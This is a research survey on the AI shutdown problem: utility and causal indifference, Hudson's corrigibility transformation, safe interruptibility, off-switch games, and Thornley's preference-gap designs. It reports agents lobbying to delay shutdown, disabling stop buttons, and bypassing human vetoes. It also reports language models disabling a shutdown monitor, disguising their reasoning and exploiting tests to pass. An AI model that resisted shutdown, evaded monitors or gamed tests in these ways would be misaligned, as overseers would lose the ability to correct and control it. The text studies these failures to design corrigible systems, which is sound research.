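| Result | The agent obeys the requests that actually arise | The agent would also obey requests that never arise in practice |

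The "ability to stop" row shows the advantage of causal indifference over utility indifference. Utility indifference requires the designer to ensure that no attractive early action creates an unstoppable subagent. With causal indifference, it is enough that some safe route exists, because the agent will look for it.

Both columns depend mostly on the vigilance row, which Carey and Everitt call a bridging assumption. They assume that an agent with no reason to influence a person's request will leave that person able to make the right request, but the manipulation example shows that the agent may not.

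### Holtman's car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, claims to satisfy all five of the 2015 requirements and adds a sixth. The running example is a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps and can build ten cars in each. A petrol car earns 2 points until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1 point. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button at the end of step 6. The agent can also build one fewer car in a step and use that capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

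With no correction, the agent used its lobbying power to delay the button press, and with enough power it prevented the press entirely. Holtman then tried adjusting the rewards by hand. When electric cars were worth 2 after the press, the agent stopped lobbying. At 1.5 it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. As in the example with the shutdown score of 10, an error in either direction gave the agent a reason to lobby.

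Holtman's correction has the agent calculate the balancing amount itself. When the button is pressed, the agent receives the value it would have expected under the old rewards minus the value it now expects under the new ones. In the simulations, this ended the lobbying at every level of lobbying power shown.

Holtman's larger departure from the 2015 work is to put the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent or anything else might alter it. Soares and colleagues treated it as outside the world, where no event could damage it, and Holtman argues that this caused part of their negative result. If the function changed, the agent's successor would pursue something else and score worse by the agent's present standards, so the agent has a reason to protect the whole function, including the part that makes it respond to the button.

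The corrected agent could predict exactly when the press would come, but it ignored this when investing and so neglected what it would need afterward. In one run it spent step 6 improving a petrol line it would never use again. In another, it would not give up one car to save the equipment it would later need to build electric ones. Holtman therefore added a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain the sensors and machinery it needs to shut down at least minimally well. The agent loses 10,000 points whenever the best score it could achieve under the post-press rewards falls below a set minimum. With that penalty, it gave up the car. It also chose to build a second petrol line that it could stop, rather than an equally expensive one that it couldn't.

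However, the penalty covers only what the post-press rewards count. They count finished petrol cars, so a subagent that makes only petrol engines can run forever without reducing the agent's reward. For subagents in general, Holtman assumes that an advanced agent will usually want ones it can stop and redirect, because it can't be sure what it will need them for later. This is plausible for a factory manager, but it doesn't prove that agents will meet the requirement that utility indifference failed.

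The proof also places three constraints on the world:

- The agent always has, and takes, a best action that leaves its reward function intact.
- The reward for an event doesn't depend on which agent is calculating it.
- Nothing in the world reacts to the difference between one reward function and another inside the agent's computer. (An improved version of the agent does without this one.)

Two examples with imaginary animals show what can go wrong. In the first, an unstoppable weasel chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its reward function, which no design can withstand. In the second, a cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it will delete its own correction. The agent turned down four cars but accepted six, then went back to lobbying. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the cat had to offer about 5,000 cars. But the penalty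 also makes extortion easier, because an attacker can now demand two cars for not tampering with the function, and the agent will hand them over even if the threat isn't very credible.

An indifferent agent can be relied on to leave its stop button alone only if tampering with it would set back the agent's goals. When disabling or pressing the button raised that step's car production by 1 per cent, the agent did one or the other. When doing either lowered production by 1 per cent, it left the button alone. Holtman suggests protecting the system with a default-off button that relies on signed permission messages from an operations centre. To forge them, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre, using resources it could have spent on making cars. This way of designing the agent's goals therefore still depends on how well people protect the hardware.

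Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in an online discussion after reading only the first few pages of Holtman's paper. He thought Holtman used "corrigible" for a formal property that might match corrigible behaviour in some situations, and that readers would take the paper to promise the behaviour itself. He also doubted that a designer could reliably identify the event "people press the button" within a very capable agent's picture of the world. If the switch is just a signal that reads 0 or 1, the agent needs some way to tell a person's press from a rock falling on the button.

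Holtman answered that today's systems routinely pick out such signals, and accepted that the point about wording was broadly correct. Holtman had used "corrigible" as shorthand for the six properties under the stated conditions. Turner's objection does not show that the mathematics is wrong, but it limits what anyone may conclude from it. Holtman notes in the revised paper that a later paper describes an agent that provably meets every requirement on the list and is still less corrigible than people would like.

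### A refusal the agent has no reason to use

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives the agent a free way to refuse a stop and then removes its reason to use it. Hudson treats shutdown as one kind of update to an agent's goal, and converts an existing goal into a new one in four steps:

1. The designer attaches a choice to every action. The agent can accept any update that arrives through an official channel while it acts, or refuse it at no cost. An agent that can refuse for free has no reason to pay for any other way of blocking updates.
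2. For each action, the agent estimates the long-run score it would get under the original goal if it took that action and refused all updates.
3. The agent receives this estimate as its reward as soon as it chooses the action, whether it accepts updates or refuses them. It gives no weight to later rewards.
4. It receives a small bonus if it chooses to accept.

In the earlier example, the task is worth 10, a shutdown is worth 2 and the button has a 0.3 chance of being pressed. Here, disabling the button also takes a detour that lowers the payoff by 1, and the bonus for accepting is 0.5.

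| What the agent does | Score under the original goal | Score under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the task, refuses a stop | 10 | 10 |
| Goes straight to the task, accepts a stop | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Disables the button first, refuses a stop | 9 | 9 |
| Disables the button first, accepts a stop | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight to its task and refuses to stop. If the designer only forbids refusal, the agent disables the button, because doing so scores 9 instead of 7.6. Under the new goal, the agent does best by going straight to the task and accepting a stop.

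Hudson proves that this conversion yields a corrigible goal, meaning that the agent would choose the same actions if official updates could never change its goal. The agent also performs as well by the original goal as an unconverted agent would, at least until the first update request. These results assume that the original goal places no value on its own survival, that refusing an update does not reduce the agent's performance, and that every other way of blocking an update reduces it at least slightly. The performance result also assumes that the world responds in the same way to the same action, whatever the agent's goal.

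The button that needs upkeep breaks the last of these, because letting it decay saves 0.1. A converted agent gets 10.5 for neglecting the button and 10.4 for maintaining it, so it neglects the button, as the utility-indifferent agent did. The designer would have to write the upkeep into the original goal or arrange for somebody else to do it. Hudson also relies on the original goal for vigilance and caution.

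To handle subagents, Hudson lets the agent refuse updates on their behalf and heavily penalizes any action that creates an agent without the same property. The designer needs a list of such actions. Hudson doesn't attempt a complete list, but suggests a stopgap, which is to list actions that train a neural network on a goal that isn't corrigible.

Giving an AI a working veto is also uncomfortable, because the theorem covers only an agent that has the converted goal. Training might produce an agent that has some other goal and can still veto updates. Hudson replies that training would always reward accepting an update more than refusing it, so an agent would probably learn to accept updates even if it never pursued a well-defined goal.

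Small experiments give this some support. Hudson trained simple agents to cross a grid to a target, with an official shutdown tile on the way that sent a stop signal 90 per cent of the time. In 64 training runs, agents with the converted goal accepted a shutdown 89 per cent of the time, close to the maximum possible. None of the four alternatives got above 10 per cent in the same setting. In one of them, the agent couldn't refuse a shutdown, and as in the table, this taught it to disable the official shutdown signal, which it did in 62.5 per cent of runs.

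Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected them planning to cheat. When the instructions mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. When the instructions described the converted goal instead, they did so 1 per cent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They still cheated in about nine cases out of ten, which is expected because the design changes only how an agent treats a stop. But describing a goal in a prompt mainly tests whether a model follows the description. Hudson has not yet tried training language models on converted goals, and a model that had picked up different aims in training might not treat the goal in the prompt as its own.

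### Interruptions as lessons

The agents discussed so far work out in advance how a stop would affect their score, but an agent can also learn to avoid stops without this reasoning. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that brought the highest rewards. If an interruption reduces its reward, the agent can learn to avoid interruptions, even though the operator never meant to teach it that.

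A robot mower might earn a reward of 6 for cutting the front lawn and 10 for the back. Children often play at the back, so the owner makes the mower drive home on half of its trips there, and it earns nothing for those trips. Trips to the back therefore earn 5 on average, so the mower may learn to stay at the front. It could also learn to prevent the interruptions if it found an action that did so.

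Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, ask when a learning agent escapes this bias. Roughly, they call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy ends up being the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Whether it does can depend on a single term in the learning rule. Once the mower has driven to the back lawn, it updates its estimate of what going there is worth. Two standard methods do this differently:

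- Q-learning uses the value of the *best* action available at the back lawn.
- Sarsa uses the value of the action the mower *actually took* next.

Q-learning uses the value of the best action at the back lawn, which is mowing, worth 10, even when the owner sends the mower home. The estimate settles at 10, and the mower keeps preferring the back lawn. Sarsa uses the action the mower actually takes next, which is mowing half the time and driving home the other half, so the estimate settles at about 5 and the mower switches to the front. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa needs only a small change, which is to use the action the mower's own policy would have picked at the back lawn, whatever the owner then made it do. They extend the result to idealised agents, too powerful for any real computer to run, in worlds that follow deterministic,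 computable rules.

The proof holds only if people limit how often they interrupt. If the owner stopped every trip to the back lawn before any mowing, the mower could not learn what mowing there is worth. The chance of an interruption may approach certainty over time, but only slowly enough for the mower to keep trying every option.

For example, suppose that on its nth visit to a spot the mower tries a random action with probability 1/√n, and the owner interrupts with probability 1 − 1/√n. By the hundredth visit the owner interrupts 90 per cent of the time, and by the ten-thousandth 99 per cent. The chance that the mower tries something at random and the owner lets it is 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so over an endless series of visits the mower tries every action as often as it needs to. If the owner instead let it carry on only with probability 1/n,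 the chances would add up to less than 3, and the mower might never find out about the back lawn. An operator facing a dangerous machine can't be expected to limit interruptions in this way. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, not while the mower is still learning.

Newspapers called the safe interruptibility result Google's "big red button", although installing a button is the easy part. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) more modestly called it a new angle of attack on corrigibility. The theorem covers temporary interruptions, after which the agent keeps learning, and it treats each one as a forced change in the agent's own action. The guarantee can fail if interruptions are recorded differently. Suppose an owner often stops a robot mower on the back lawn with a button that locks its wheels, but the software still records the action as "mow". The mower would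 learn that mowing there often earns no reward. Even Q-learning would then steer it away from the back lawn, or towards anything that kept the wheels from locking.

Hudson points out that the approach also needs a description of the world that leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals. A more capable system might well have a fuller picture that includes its own switch. A policy that is best in a world without interruptions also gives the agent no reason to protect the means of interrupting it. If the quickest way to the back lawn runs over the cable from the owner's stop button, a safely interruptible mower will drive over the cable and cut it.

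## Making the AI uncertain about what people want

The designs so far give an agent a fixed goal and adjust its rewards so that it loses nothing by being stopped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead give a robot the goal of getting whatever the person wants, but leave it unsure exactly what that is. If the person reaches for the off switch, the robot can infer that its plan would probably not serve that goal, so it has a reason to keep the switch working.

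### The off-switch game

The off-switch game has one robot, one person and one plan. The plan is worth U to the person, who knows U. The robot has only beliefs about U, in the form of a probability for each value it might take. The robot moves first and has three choices:

| The robot's choice | Result if the person would allow the plan | Result if the person would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
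| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer: announce the plan and wait | U | 0 |

Acting immediately stands for every way of bypassing the person, including disabling the switch. The robot and the person have the same score, the person's utility.

A rational person allows the plan if U is zero or more and stops it if U is negative, so deferring gives U or zero, whichever is higher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is 99 per cent sure that its plan is good.

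The result closely resembles a theorem the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. For example, a driver who checks a free traffic report may find a better route, and otherwise takes the route they had planned. In the off-switch game, the person's decision serves as the free evidence.

The proof depends on the person's decision being linked to U. Suppose lightning trips the switch instead. If the robot waits, the plan goes ahead with some probability p, regardless of how good or bad the plan is, so waiting is worth p times the plan's average value. The robot then does better by acting at once if that average is positive, or by switching itself off if it is negative.

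### Booking a hotel for Alice

Russell illustrates the theorem with an example in which Alice's AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book her an expensive hotel. Rob estimates that the hotel is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value in that range equally likely.

- If Rob books, the average result is 10.
- If Rob does nothing, the result is 0.
- If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice says yes, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

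The extra 8 points come from avoiding the 40 per cent of cases in which Alice would have disliked the hotel, where the average loss would have been 20 points.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shifts the range to between −10 and 90, so Rob is 90 per cent sure Alice wants the hotel. Booking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still asks, but asking gains only half a point. If the time and annoyance of being asked outweigh that half point for Alice, Rob will book without asking.

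*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines three assumptions, including that the person's answer is free and that the game lasts for one round. Refusing a hotel cancels one decision, but a shutdown also ends everything the robot might have done later. If Alice's "no" would switch Rob off for good, and Rob's future work is worth V to her, then in the first example booking is worth 10 + V and asking is worth 18 + 0.6V. Rob therefore asks only if V is below 20, which is less than two more bookings like this one would be worth.

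However, a rational Alice would also consider Rob's future work. She would switch Rob off only if the hotel was bad enough to outweigh all of that work, so asking would again be Rob's best choice. Rob would still have a reason not to ask if Alice considered only the hotel, or if she valued Rob's future work less than Rob does.

### How small an error rate breaks the theorem

Alice's answer may also be wrong. A bad line might turn her "yes" into a "no", or she might lie, perhaps to herself. Let e be the probability that Rob receives the wrong answer, and suppose that it is the same in both directions. Neth reports that in the second example, Rob does better by booking without asking once e is above about 1.2 per cent. The formula behind this takes only a little arithmetic, which is worked out here from Neth's numbers and is not Neth's own presentation:

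- Alice wants the hotel and Rob hears "yes": probability 0.9(1 − e), worth 45.
- Alice doesn't want it and Rob hears "yes": probability 0.1e, worth −5.
- Rob hears "no": worth 0.

Asking is therefore worth 40.5(1 − e) − 0.5e = 40.5 − 41e. Booking is worth 40, so it is the better choice once e exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent.

The same calculation for the first example gives 18 − 26e, which stays above 10 until e reaches about 31 per cent, so a less confident Rob still defers at a much higher error rate. If the range runs from −1 to 99, an error rate of about one in 10,000 is enough to make Rob act without asking. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, there is a Rob confident enough not to defer.

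Good's theorem still holds in all these cases, because deferring is different from learning. Rob would be willing to hear Alice's answer if it could then choose what to do. If e is 2 per cent and Rob hears "no", it thinks there is about an 84 per cent chance that Alice doesn't want the hotel. But she would lose only 5 points on average if Rob books it and she doesn't want it, and 45 if Rob doesn't book it and she does, so Rob books anyway.

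Defenders can reply that if Alice's answers really are that unreliable and Rob's beliefs are accurate, booking serves her better on average. Neth accepts this for a Rob with sensible beliefs. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the game for people who can't write down their preferences correctly, and writing down the right starting beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. In a case Neth borrows from Russell, Rob has a plan to stop climate change that will permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob were confident enough, it would go ahead without asking.

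### Which mistakes matter

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot needs only five numbers: the chance that the plan is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case. It should act without asking if

(chance the plan is good) × (chance of a mistaken veto) × (average gain)

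is greater than

(chance the plan is bad) × (chance of a correct veto) × (average loss).

(Their printed theorem and corollary contain misprints. This version follows from the proof.)

In Neth's example, the first product is 40.5 times the chance that Alice vetoes a good hotel, and the second is 0.5 times the chance that she vetoes a bad one. Rob stops asking because Alice sometimes vetoes good hotels. If she never did, Rob would gain by asking even if she vetoed only a few of the bad ones, since it would have booked the others anyway.

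This is in some tension with Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition, which allows a person to ask for shutdown too often. If someone always asks for shutdown, the request gives the robot no information, so a robot that expects its plan to do good would bypass them. In this design, a nervous operator who stops the robot too often can weaken its reason to accept being stopped.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people shouldn't be able to switch a robot off, such as a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car. They also prove that a robot that is certain about what a person wants has no reason to defer to that person unless the person is perfectly rational.

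For adults, they model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake:

chance of allowing the plan = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A β close to zero describes a nearly rational person, and a very large β describes someone who chooses almost at random. At β = 10, the person allows a plan worth 30 about 95 per cent of the time and a plan worth 1 about 52 per cent. If Alice errs in this way in Neth's example, Rob keeps asking her unless she wrongly vetoes more than about one good hotel in 20, compared with one in 80 when all her mistakes are equally likely. So the 1.2 per cent threshold is low partly because the example assumes an unfavourable error pattern.

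Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot made very unsure of everything, so that it always asks, is less useful because it can't tell which plan is worth proposing. The loss grows with the number of plans it has to choose between.

### Learning from orders, and disobeying some

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a person. The robot treats each order as evidence of what the person wants, then does whatever looks best given all the evidence so far. The paper proves that, if the robot's model of the person is correct, it does at least as well on average as a robot that obeys every order. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person is rational.

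As the robot learns what the person wants, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. Disobeying helps most when the person gives poor orders, but poor orders also slow the robot's learning. Milli and colleagues think some disobedience is reasonable. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual.

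They are more cautious about robots with imperfect models. In their simulations, the person's preferences depended on ten features of each option. A robot whose model left out some of these features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, if a car's model includes speed and fuel but not noise, the car may treat a passenger's order to go slowly past a hospital as a mistake. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features was more obedient, and still did better than a blindly obedient one.

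Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it infers the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether those preferences would lead it to give the same order. If they often wouldn't, its model is probably wrong, and it keeps obeying. This improved results in the simulations with missing features. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

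### A sign error in the reward

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a more basic fault. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows.

In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one. The risky option is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. The robot doesn't know which kind of person it is working for, but it can learn from their orders. In one case in ten, a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus sign should be, so the robot calculates the value as +54 instead of −50.

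The faulty robot believes that the risky option is better for everybody. It can learn which kind of person it is dealing with, but neither answer changes its choice. If the person tells it to shut down, it ignores them. In one case out of 20, a faulty robot meets someone who would lose 50 points, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average result is negative.

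Carey then hard-codes the robot to stop when told to. The person orders the safe option, then orders a shutdown if the robot heads for the risky one. This gives 1 point in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the tenth, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route on which nobody can press the button, it takes that route, and the average becomes negative again.

The ten-order check doesn't reliably catch such faults either. Carey describes a robot whose software treats two different actions as one. The person keeps choosing the better action, and the robot records that it predicted every choice correctly. When the check ends, the robot starts taking the worse one. If the better action was shutting down, the robot can pass the check and then never shut down.

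Freedman and Gleave observe that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that Carey's criticism did not lead people to abandon CIRL. That is fair, but a shutdown button is meant for cases when something else has gone wrong. Carey therefore asks for a small, simple shutdown module that people can verify separately and that still works if the robot's beliefs or rewards are badly mistaken. The robot would also need a small incentive to keep the module. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within CIRL.

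### When the AI knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that an AI can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares.

In one of their examples, an AI has written a script to delete some files. The script suits either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the AI knows which script it has written, and only the user knows which system is running. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the script gives these results:

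| | Script for the old system | Script for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a user with the old system refuses, because the script is worth −1 to them on average. A user with the new system agrees, because it is worth 2 to them. The average value of always asking is therefore 1.

The AI does better if it runs the old-system script without asking and asks only about the new one. Users who are asked then know the question is about the new script, so those with the old system refuse and those with the new system agree. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

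Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if it has no useful information that the person lacks. In the script example, the AI could name the script, and the user would then make the right decision every time, for an average of 2.

Giving the user only part of the AI's information can have the opposite effect. The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) argues that one extra message can take an AI from always deferring to almost never deferring. A simpler example shows how this can happen. The AI has one of three scripts, the user has one of four computer setups, and all twelve combinations are equally likely:

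| | Script A | Script B | Script C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| Setup 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| Setup 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| Setup 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If the AI can't send any information with its question, its best policy is to always ask. The user then agrees only with setup 4, where every script works, and the average is 2.5.

Suppose the AI can now attach one of two labels to its question. It does best to use one label for script A and the other for script B, so that the user can also agree to A on setup 1 and to B on setup 2. That leaves no label for script C. If the AI asks about C with B's label, the user will agree on setups 2 and 4, for a total of 8 points. Running C without asking gives a total of 9 across the four setups, so the AI stops asking about C, and the average rises to 3.25. With a third label, it would go back to asking every time, and the average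 would be about 3.6.

Giving the user more information can also make the AI defer less. In a variant of the file-deletion game, the AI always asks when the user knows only the first digit of the system's version number. If the user can see the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run one of its two scripts without asking.

These AIs bypass the user only because it makes the user better off, so it isn't obvious that anyone should object. Garber and colleagues reply that the score in such a model may leave out some of what people care about, in which case the highest-scoring plan may not be the best. They also say they don't know how often games like theirs arise in practice. The result about full communication is somewhat reassuring, but an AI that knows much more than its operator may have no way to communicate everything it knows.

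### An AI that would rather not know

Neth also questions whether an AI would want free information. Good's theorem covers agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent may avoid evidence because it might be misleading if the agent gives extra weight to the worst outcomes or dislikes choices whose probabilities it can't determine precisely. Designers might have good reasons to build such agents, since many people share these attitudes.

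An agent may also doubt its own reasoning. Exact updating is too slow for many large problems, and any physical machine can malfunction. Suppose that, in the example with the range from −10 to 90, Rob hears Alice's true answer and then decides for itself, but with probability q a fault makes it do the opposite of what she said. Listening is then worth 40.5 − 41q, the same formula as for Alice's errors with q in place of e. Rob should ignore her once q exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

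This objection applies when Alice can be wrong or when Rob chooses what to do with her answer. It has less force against the original game, where Alice is always right and her decision takes effect automatically. In that game, asking is at least as good as booking whatever the hotel's value, so even a very cautious Rob should ask. Faults in Rob's updating don't matter because it has nothing left to decide after she answers.

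### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation, which is that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the person's decision. If the robot has another way to learn, it may do better by disabling the switch, gathering the information and then deciding alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture" for this reason.

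Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. A robot that defers because people know more about its goal also has a reason to learn what they know by observing them. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer.

Suppose Rob reads all of Alice's old messages and hotel reviews and concludes that this hotel is worth between 35 and 45 to her. Rob no longer thinks it could be bad for her. Asking is worth 40(1 − e) and booking is worth 40, so Rob will book if there is any chance of a wrong answer. That does no harm if Rob has learned correctly. But if Alice has recently become afraid of lifts and Rob's model doesn't allow for such a fear, she will say "no" and Rob will treat her answer as a mistake.

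Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute between MIRI and Russell's centre at Berkeley over this method. In its example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI isn't sure which colour that is, so it has a reason to ask about the colour, but no reason to ask whether people want paperclips. The method therefore depends on the AI being uncertain about the thing its designers got wrong.

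Defenders of the approach reply that an AI that has really learned what people want no longer needs correcting, and that it makes little sense to demand that it keep deferring to people who know less than it does. If it has learned the wrong thing, they say, the fault lies in how it learns. The critics agree, but they want shutdown to work even if nobody has fixed that fault, and they seem right about this. Uncertainty may still be useful for a long time, because people's preferences are complicated and an AI may take years to learn them all.

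### What remains of the guarantee

The theorem is sound, and the counterexamples all change its assumptions. In the wider game, an AI that expects its plan to do good will defer if it expects the person's correct vetoes to prevent more harm than their mistaken vetoes cause. The AI makes this comparison using its own beliefs, so even operators who improve their judgement may not know whether it will defer.

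Neth sees a dilemma for anyone trying to prove that AI is beneficial. Interesting proofs need strong assumptions, which may hold only for agents that nobody will build. Weakening the assumptions covers more agents but leaves little that can be proved. Neth also notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, so the theorem gives little reason to expect either that those models will defer or that they won't.

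Some later designs keep the uncertainty but don't rely on it alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks deference above the task, so that the AI can't trade deference away for a better result. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines uncertainty with ranked goals and with preferences that leave some pairs of options uncompared.

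## Making the AI neutral about when it stops, or giving it shutdown as a goal

An AI that learns what people want may eventually stop deferring to them, and an indifferent AI may fail to maintain its stop button. Two other designs change an AI's preferences about how long it runs. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent with no preference between stopping sooner and stopping later. Other researchers propose making shutdown the AI's main goal but putting it out of reach, so that only a dangerously capable system could switch itself off.

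### Why a useful agent cares about its button

Thornley begins with three theorems about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 30 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one.

According to the first theorem, an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers the outcome without one, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. The theorem covers many more agents than the utility maximisers that Soares and colleagues studied. Most of its conditions are mild. For example, the agent's preferences must not be circular, and it must think at least one step ahead and prefer a higher chance of a better outcome.

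One condition, that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself, looks easier to break. Designers could try to train the agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that they could rely on this. An agent can block a button in many ways, such as by building a decoy, and it might learn to avoid only the ones that came up in training. The dislike might also be too weak to hold when the agent meets an unusually good opportunity.

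The second theorem concerns how often an agent will care about the button. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. To be useful, it has to prefer finding five facts to finding four, at least when both runs end at the same time. If a run can be short or long and can turn up 0 to 5 facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. An agent that can rank any two outcomes, or judge them exactly equal, can be indifferent about at most six of those pairs, because each short run can be exactly as good as at most one long run. For example, if a short run with three facts is exactly as good as a long run with two, then a long run with three must be better. The agent therefore has a preference in at least 30 pairs, and each preference can give it a reason to interfere with the button.

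The third theorem concerns patience, meaning a willingness to give up something now for more later. Suppose the agent can either find 50 facts in the first hour and none in the second, or spend the first hour preparing and find 101 in the second. A useful agent should prepare. If it also doesn't care whether it is switched off after the first hour or left idle through the second, it must prefer preparing and finding 101 facts to finding 50 and being switched off. It will therefore give up 50 facts in the first hour to prevent a shutdown.

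More generally, Thornley proves that a patient agent will sometimes make sacrifices to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, and that a more patient agent will make larger ones. Designers could make an agent so impatient that tampering is never worthwhile, but it would then be no good at long projects.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doesn't challenge the first theorem's proof, but argues that the theorem shows little about emergencies, because its agent has received no request to stop. Thorstad's dog would like to eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when told to. An agent that would rather keep running may likewise prefer to stop once somebody asks. The request is evidence that continuing will turn out badly, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may dislike ignoring one. The dog sometimes disobeys, but Thorstad is confident that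 "he will not eat me", and thinks it takes strong extra assumptions to get from an imperfectly obedient agent to one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

The argument about evidence comes from the off-switch game and fails in the same cases, such as when the AI is confident that the person is mistaken. The evidence may also come too late. In Thorstad's version, the agent decides what to do about the button after hearing the request, but an agent that prefers to keep running could disable the button before anyone makes a request.

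### Preferences with gaps

The second and third theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning it can rank any two outcomes or judge them exactly equal. Thornley proposes dropping this assumption.

People often have incomplete preferences. Suppose a student has offers to study music in Vienna and law in Leeds, and prefers neither. If she were exactly indifferent, a £100 grant for Vienna would make her prefer Vienna. But suppose that even with the grant she has no preference between the two, although she would rather have Vienna with the grant than without it. She then has a gap in her preferences between Vienna and Leeds, rather than being indifferent.

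Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, want an agent to have such a gap between any two runs of different lengths. They call this pattern POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is one complete run. The fact-finding agent would still prefer a run with five facts to a run of the same length with four. It would have no preference between a short run with five facts and a long run with any number of facts, just as the £100 doesn't give the student a preference.

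An agent like this can be patient without being willing to give anything up for more time. It prefers finding 101 facts in the second hour to finding 50 in the first, because both runs last two hours. But it has no preference between either of them and a run that finds 50 facts and stops after an hour. The third theorem requires the agent to value an idle second hour exactly as much as an early stop, whereas this agent lacks a preference between them without valuing them equally.

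Suppose now that the agent can spend some time blocking its button. That costs it one fact however long it runs, but makes a long run more likely:

| | Facts in a short run | Facts in a long run | Chance of a long run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 4 | 10 | 50% | 7 |
| Blocks the button | 3 | 9 | 90% | 8.4 |

An ordinary agent chooses by the last column, so it blocks the button. A neutral agent compares only runs of the same length. Blocking the button yields one fewer fact in both short and long runs, so the neutral agent leaves the button alone.

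The table's argument doesn't follow from POST alone, because POST concerns definite outcomes and blocking the button is a gamble. It also needs the principle, roughly, that the agent won't take a gamble that makes it worse off at every run length. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* says only that the missing preferences will "plausibly" keep an agent from spending resources to change how long it runs.

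The design also works only if blocking shutdown puts the agent at a disadvantage. If there is no disadvantage, the agent has no reason to avoid blocking. If blocking brings a small benefit however long the agent runs, the agent will block shutdown, as Holtman's factory agent did.

### Training an agent to vary its run length

Conventional training rewards an agent for everything it collects, so the agent learns to prefer long runs if they let it collect more. Thornley and colleagues instead use a reward called DReST ("discounted reward for same-length trajectories"). The agent plays the same environment several times, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing runs of the same length.

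Suppose, for illustration, that the agent earns 1 point for doing as well as anyone could in a run of the length it chose, and that each earlier run of that length in the series cuts the reward by 10 per cent. Over four runs, an agent that always plays perfectly earns:

- 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44 if it always chooses the long run
- 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.8 if it takes turns
- about 3.71 on average if it tosses a coin each time

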